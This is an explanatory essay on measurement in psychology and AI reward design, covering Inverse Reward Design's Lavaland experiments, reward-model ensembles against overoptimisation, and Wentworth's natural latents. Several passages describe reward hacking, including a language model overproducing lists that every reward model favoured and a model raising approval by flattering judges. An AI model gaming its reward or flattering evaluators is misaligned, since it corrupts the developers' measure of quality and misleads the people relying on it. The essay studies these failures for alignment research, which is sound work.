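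The psychologists Feest describes treat a test as an indicator of intelligence from the start, so anyone may ask them for evidence that it is one. The psychologist Vessonen describes doesn't need such evidence, because she makes no claim about anything beyond the test. But she also can't call her test accurate or inaccurate. She can check only its precision, meaning how consistent its results are when she repeats it under similar conditions. Vessonen accepts this, and says the psychologist can ask about accuracy once she is ready to propose a definition that doesn't mention the test.

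Vessonen is cautious because the usual checks on psychological tests prove less than psychologists think. In 2017 Andrew Maul took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the word "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". The answers still did well on the standard statistical checks, and so did answers to a questionnaire made of meaningless filler text.

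She uses Carnap's criteria to answer the charge that such definitions are arbitrary. A new concept should stay close to the old one, be exact and simple, and above all be fruitful, which means that scientists can use it in many generalisations. Defining intelligence as strength of grip would fail the first criterion. Judging fruitfulness requires evidence, since only research can show which generalisations hold.

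Her answer to fragmentation is that researchers can connect two tests statistically without claiming that the tests measure the same thing. Mark Zimmerman and colleagues did this in 2004 for two scales of depression, one of which gives more weight to bodily symptoms. They worked out which score on one scale corresponds to the score researchers treat as recovery on the other. The conversion is useful but reliable only for patients like those in the sample. A man who sleeps badly because of arthritis may score higher on the scale that emphasizes bodily symptoms without being more depressed.

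Vessonen proposes that psychologists attach the name of the questionnaire to every claim, so that a study finds an association between income and well-being "as expressed in questionnaire Q". This is a good rule for reporting research, but it relies on readers noticing the label and on researchers revising the definition when it stops being useful. A program that maximises a score receives only the number, with no indication that the definition behind it is provisional.

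### A reward as a clue to what the designer wants

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a program to treat its reward function as provisional. The program takes the function as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects to find only dirt and grass, so she tests her reward function on maps that contain only those. The robot then meets lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

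They compare the idea to ordinary conversation. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". The program similarly infers why Alice would have written this reward function, given the maps she had in front of her.

A route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let w* be the weights that express what Alice really wants and w̃ the weights she writes down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes the robot takes on the training map when it follows w̃. The researchers assume that

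P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

In words, Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour on the training map that she would really like. The number β expresses how good a designer she is. At β = 0 she writes at random, and at high values she almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for w*:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*),

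where Z(w*) adds up the exponential over every reward function she could have written. Dividing by it stops a candidate from winning merely because it gives every route a high score.

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, one across eight cells of dirt and one across four cells of grass. If Alice cares only about speed, each cell scores −1, so the dirt route is worth −8 and the grass route −4. If she also wants to protect the grass, each grass cell scores −3, so the grass route is worth −12. She writes a reward function that sends the robot across the dirt. Assume β = 1 and that her only alternative was a function that sends it across the grass. The probability that she would write this function is e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁴), or 1.8 per cent, if she cares only about speed, and 98.2 per cent if she also wants to protect the grass. If the two motives were equally likely beforehand, the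 program should now assign a probability of 98.2 per cent to her wanting to protect the grass.

Neither route contains lava, so its value does not affect the calculation. The exponents are the same whether a lava cell is worth −10, 0 or +10 to Alice, and each possibility remains as probable as it was before she wrote anything. This puts Bridgman's warning about the range already tried into a formula, although he would have called the value of lava meaningless, whereas here it is unknown.

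The program still has to act under this uncertainty, and maximising the expected reward would ignore it. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, its average value is 0. A route with three dirt cells, at −1 each, and one lava cell then has an expected value of −3. An eight-cell detour is worth −8, so the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case over a sample of candidate rewards. In the worst case, the lava route is worth −13 and the detour −8, so the robot takes the detour.

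Planning for the worst case needs a baseline for comparison, because adding a constant to every feature can change which route has the best worst case, even though it never changes which is best on average. The researchers tried several baselines, and the average features of the training routes worked best. They attributed this to the similarity between their test maps and their training maps.

### Tests in Lavaland

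The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava on test maps that were 5 per cent lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, inverse reward design reliably kept it out. They also tested a form of reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors, both of which identified every terrain correctly on the training maps. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Alice's reward function would have worked just as well in training with its weights on either sensor, so the program had no way to determine which one she meant to rely on. Planning for the worst case sent the robot to a target on which both sensors agreed.

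In a harder version, the robot had no indicators and instead received 50 numbers from each cell, which varied with the terrain. In one condition the researchers fitted Alice's reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, and the results were nearly as good as before. In the other they first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then attached rewards to the labels. Every method did much worse in this condition. A robot that followed Alice's reward literally did worse because the classifier was quite likely to label some of the lava as target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to reason from the classifier's output, which made it harder to work out where Alice's reward could not be trusted. This result is more worrying because many real systems sort what they detect into categories before anything scores it.

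No real person played the part of Alice in the experiments. The researchers picked her reward functions themselves, at random in the simple cases, so they didn't test whether people write rewards in the way the formula assumes. The formula also assumes that her errors are random, but real designers may make the same mistake every time. The method can't recover her wishes if no weighted sum of the features comes close to them, which could easily happen if the robot records only the colour of each cell. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expected that it would be better for the robot to ask her.

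Later work mostly took up that suggestion. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the same assumption about designers and has the program ask Alice to choose between reward functions, picking the questions whose answers should be most informative. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then combines them, treating each as a separate observation. It reports less work for designers and better performance. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes to He and Dragan a method in which the program looks for an environment where the current reward function fails and shows it to the designer, who then revises the function.

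*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also cites proofs that, under certain conditions, an expert's behaviour in environments that work differently reveals the true reward up to a constant. These proofs do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert acts nearly as well as possible. Their result applies when nobody knows how good a person is at getting what he wants.

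### Several reward models at once

Developers of language models usually learn a reward from people's comparisons instead of writing one. Their nearest equivalent of inverse reward design is an ensemble, in which they train several reward models separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose five models score answer A at 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2, and answer B at 5.5, 1.0, 4.0, 0.5 and 1.5. A developer who used only the first model would pick B, and so would one who averaged all five, since B's average is 2.5 and A's is 2.0. A developer who plans for the worst case would compare the lowest scores and pick A, by 1.8 to 0.5. A less cautious rule subtracts some multiple of the variance from the average.

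Thomas Coste and colleagues tested both rules in 2023 by repeating Gao's experiment with ensembles of five. In some runs they also mislabelled 25 per cent of the comparisons to imitate human judges' mistakes. With best-of-n sampling, the rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final gold score by up to 70 per cent. With reinforcement learning, they always reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

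An ensemble can reduce only the errors that its members don't share. The score from model i can be written as V + C + eᵢ, where V is the target, C is an error common to all the models and eᵢ is an error specific to that model. If each error has a variance of 1, a single model's total error has a variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces this to 1.2, and averaging a thousand reduces it to about 1. Taking the lowest score has the same weakness. When C is large for some answer, all five models overrate it, and their close agreement makes the answer look safe.

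Models trained on the same comparisons share errors because the comparisons leave the same questions open for all of them. If the judges preferred clear answers and most of those were lists, the data can't show whether the judges liked clarity or lists. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. When they trained a model to give helpful answers, it produced too many lists because every reward model in the ensemble favoured them. Ensembles worked better when each member had its own pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) than when the members differed only in the final stage. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had reported in 2022 that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to its members' errors. They suspected this was because all the members came from a single pretrained model.

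Psychologists who used converging operations chose procedures for which rival explanations predicted different results. Training five reward models on one set of comparisons is closer to repeating one procedure five times. Comparing their scores shows how much the scores depend on chance in training, but not whether the judges were fooled. Models trained on the judgements of the robot hand would all have wrongly scored it as holding the ball. A better second source of evidence would go wrong for different reasons. For example, experts could check the facts in a sample of answers, or users could report a month later whether the advice worked. These checks cost more and take longer, which is why developers rely on comparisons.

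### Values as hidden variables

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice's wishes depend on things the robot can record. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that people's values are mostly about hidden variables in their own models of the world, which they infer from what they observe. A father who wants his daughter to be happy at her new school infers how happy she is from her face at breakfast and her voice on the phone. But he doesn't want cheerful phone calls for their own sake, and he would be angry if someone coached her to make them. He doesn't want a particular arrangement of atoms either, since he couldn't recognise it.

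People build proxies out of observations, but their values are about something behind the observations, which is one reason proxies fail under optimization pressure. This also creates a difficulty that Wentworth called the pointers problem. "Happiness" is a variable in the father's model, and a machine meant to promote it has to find the corresponding variable in its own, very different model. There may not be one. For example, a widow may want her husband's ghost to be at peace, and the machine's model may not contain ghosts.

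Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out conditions under which two models must share a variable, and they call a variable that meets these conditions a natural latent. A variable L is a natural latent for two observations X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything they have in common, so that someone who knows L learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁, and if either observation alone is enough to work out L. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the motions of the molecules in two litres of water, one from each end of a tank that has stood overnight. The temperature very nearly meets both conditions. Temperature together with the position of one molecule in the first litre does not, because that position cannot be worked out from the second litre.

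Suppose a second observer uses a different variable, M, which also accounts for everything the two litres have in common. Once M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of L calculated from X₁ is independent of the value calculated from X₂. Two independent values that are always equal cannot vary, so fixing M must also fix L. If M is natural too, the same argument shows that fixing L fixes M. The two observers then have the same variable under different labels, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions for conditions that hold only approximately, as they do in the tank.

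The requirement that each observation reveal the variable resembles Bridgman's test of several distinct operations, but Bridgman had no proof that people who passed his test would end up with the same concept. If happiness or pain is natural in this sense, a machine that predicts the world well should have a matching variable, and its designers could aim at that variable instead of at anyone's reports. It is still a conjecture that most of what people care about is natural. The theorem is also about what concepts refer to, not how much people care about those things, so two people can mean the same thing by "pain" and disagree about how much a fish's pain matters.

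### What makes a good measuring device

Wentworth has applied similar reasoning to tools for studying the inside of a neural network. Some researchers propose having people look at parts of a network and write down what each part does, then training a second network to produce such explanations. He compares this to making a thermometer by having people put their fingers into things and report how hot they are, then training a network to imitate the reports. A real thermometer is better because its reading is a single number that means the same to everybody, and because that number reproducibly predicts that when two things touch, the one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm. On his account, most of the scientific work lies in noticing that one number for each object can predict this.

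Developers build reward models in much the way he objects to, by training them to imitate people's reports of which answer is better. A reward model does give a single number, but its scores directly predict only what the judges would say next. They predict no other event comparable to the two objects touching. His comparison is a little unfair to imitation, since a network trained on reports of how hot things feel to the touch would probably rank bath water quite well. It would be no use to a potter, though, because there are no such reports for the inside of a lit kiln.

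One reader objected that weight and temperature are properties of a physical system at a particular time, and that people can measure them because they understand the laws governing such systems. The reader said that measuring whether an AI system is aligned would require a similar understanding, and asked whether that meant understanding all of human values. Wentworth replied that he had not proposed measuring alignment, and that people have to discover which things are natural to measure rather than choose them. The reader answered that when a goal is not natural to measure, its measures will suffer more from Goodhart's law, so people have to design them more carefully.

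The objection is partly right about the history. People made useful thermometers while many chemists still thought heat was a fluid, so they didn't need the correct theory, but they did need melting points that came out the same every time. The objection is stronger on practical grounds, because a company selling an assistant has to score its answers somehow, whether or not anyone has discovered a natural variable for the quality of an answer.

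### How a target produces its readings

Treating a reading as evidence requires some account of how the target produces it. Engineers have one for the altimeter, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to assume one for Alice. Slife, Wright and Yanchar (2016), in *Using Operational Definitions in Research*, argue that nobody can ever measure the relation between an operational definition and the construct behind it, so researchers have to defend it by conceptual argument. This would be too pessimistic for height, because a pilot can check the altimeter against a mountain that surveyors have measured. There is no agreed reference for checking measurements of values.

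Small changes in the account can greatly change the program's confidence. Suppose Alice does not care about the grass and merely copied the penalty from an old project on lawns. The program in the example above is still 98 per cent confident that she wants the robot off the grass. If its designers think highly of her and set β to 3, it puts the chance that it is wrong at only about six in a million. If they set β to 0.1, it is 60 per cent confident. The reward function she wrote does not show which value of β is right, and no value accounts for a designer who copies.

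People also disagree about whether values cause judgements. *Indexing vs. Measuring* distinguishes a hidden variable, which causes its indicators, from an index, which is caused by its indicators. Temperature is a hidden variable because warmth makes the fluid in a thermometer expand, while a consumer price index rises because the prices in its basket have risen. Replacing the goods in the basket changes what the index means, but a thermometer measures the same temperature whether it contains mercury or alcohol.

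Average approval by human judges can be treated as an index of opinion or as evidence of an answer's quality. People who think we construct our preferences when someone asks will treat it as an index, and people who think judges respond, imperfectly, to a quality the answer already has will treat it as evidence. A model that raises approval by flattering the judges has done what its developers asked if approval is an index, but has only distorted the measurement if approval is evidence. Most people object to flattery, and someone who favours an index can object too and propose a different one, such as what the judges would approve of after a week's thought. But they then have to explain why a week's thought makes the index better, and the natural explanation is that people who think longer make fewer mistakes about the answer's quality, which treats approval as evidence.

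Wentworth and Lorell propose that people do not observe their own values directly, but treat feelings of reward as evidence about them, much as they treat what they see as evidence about the world. This explains why someone can enjoy heroin intensely and still deny that he values it, since he knows that the drug produces the feeling whatever he values. He can discount the feeling only because he knows how the drug works. With an unfamiliar drug, he would not know how far to trust the feeling as evidence of his values.
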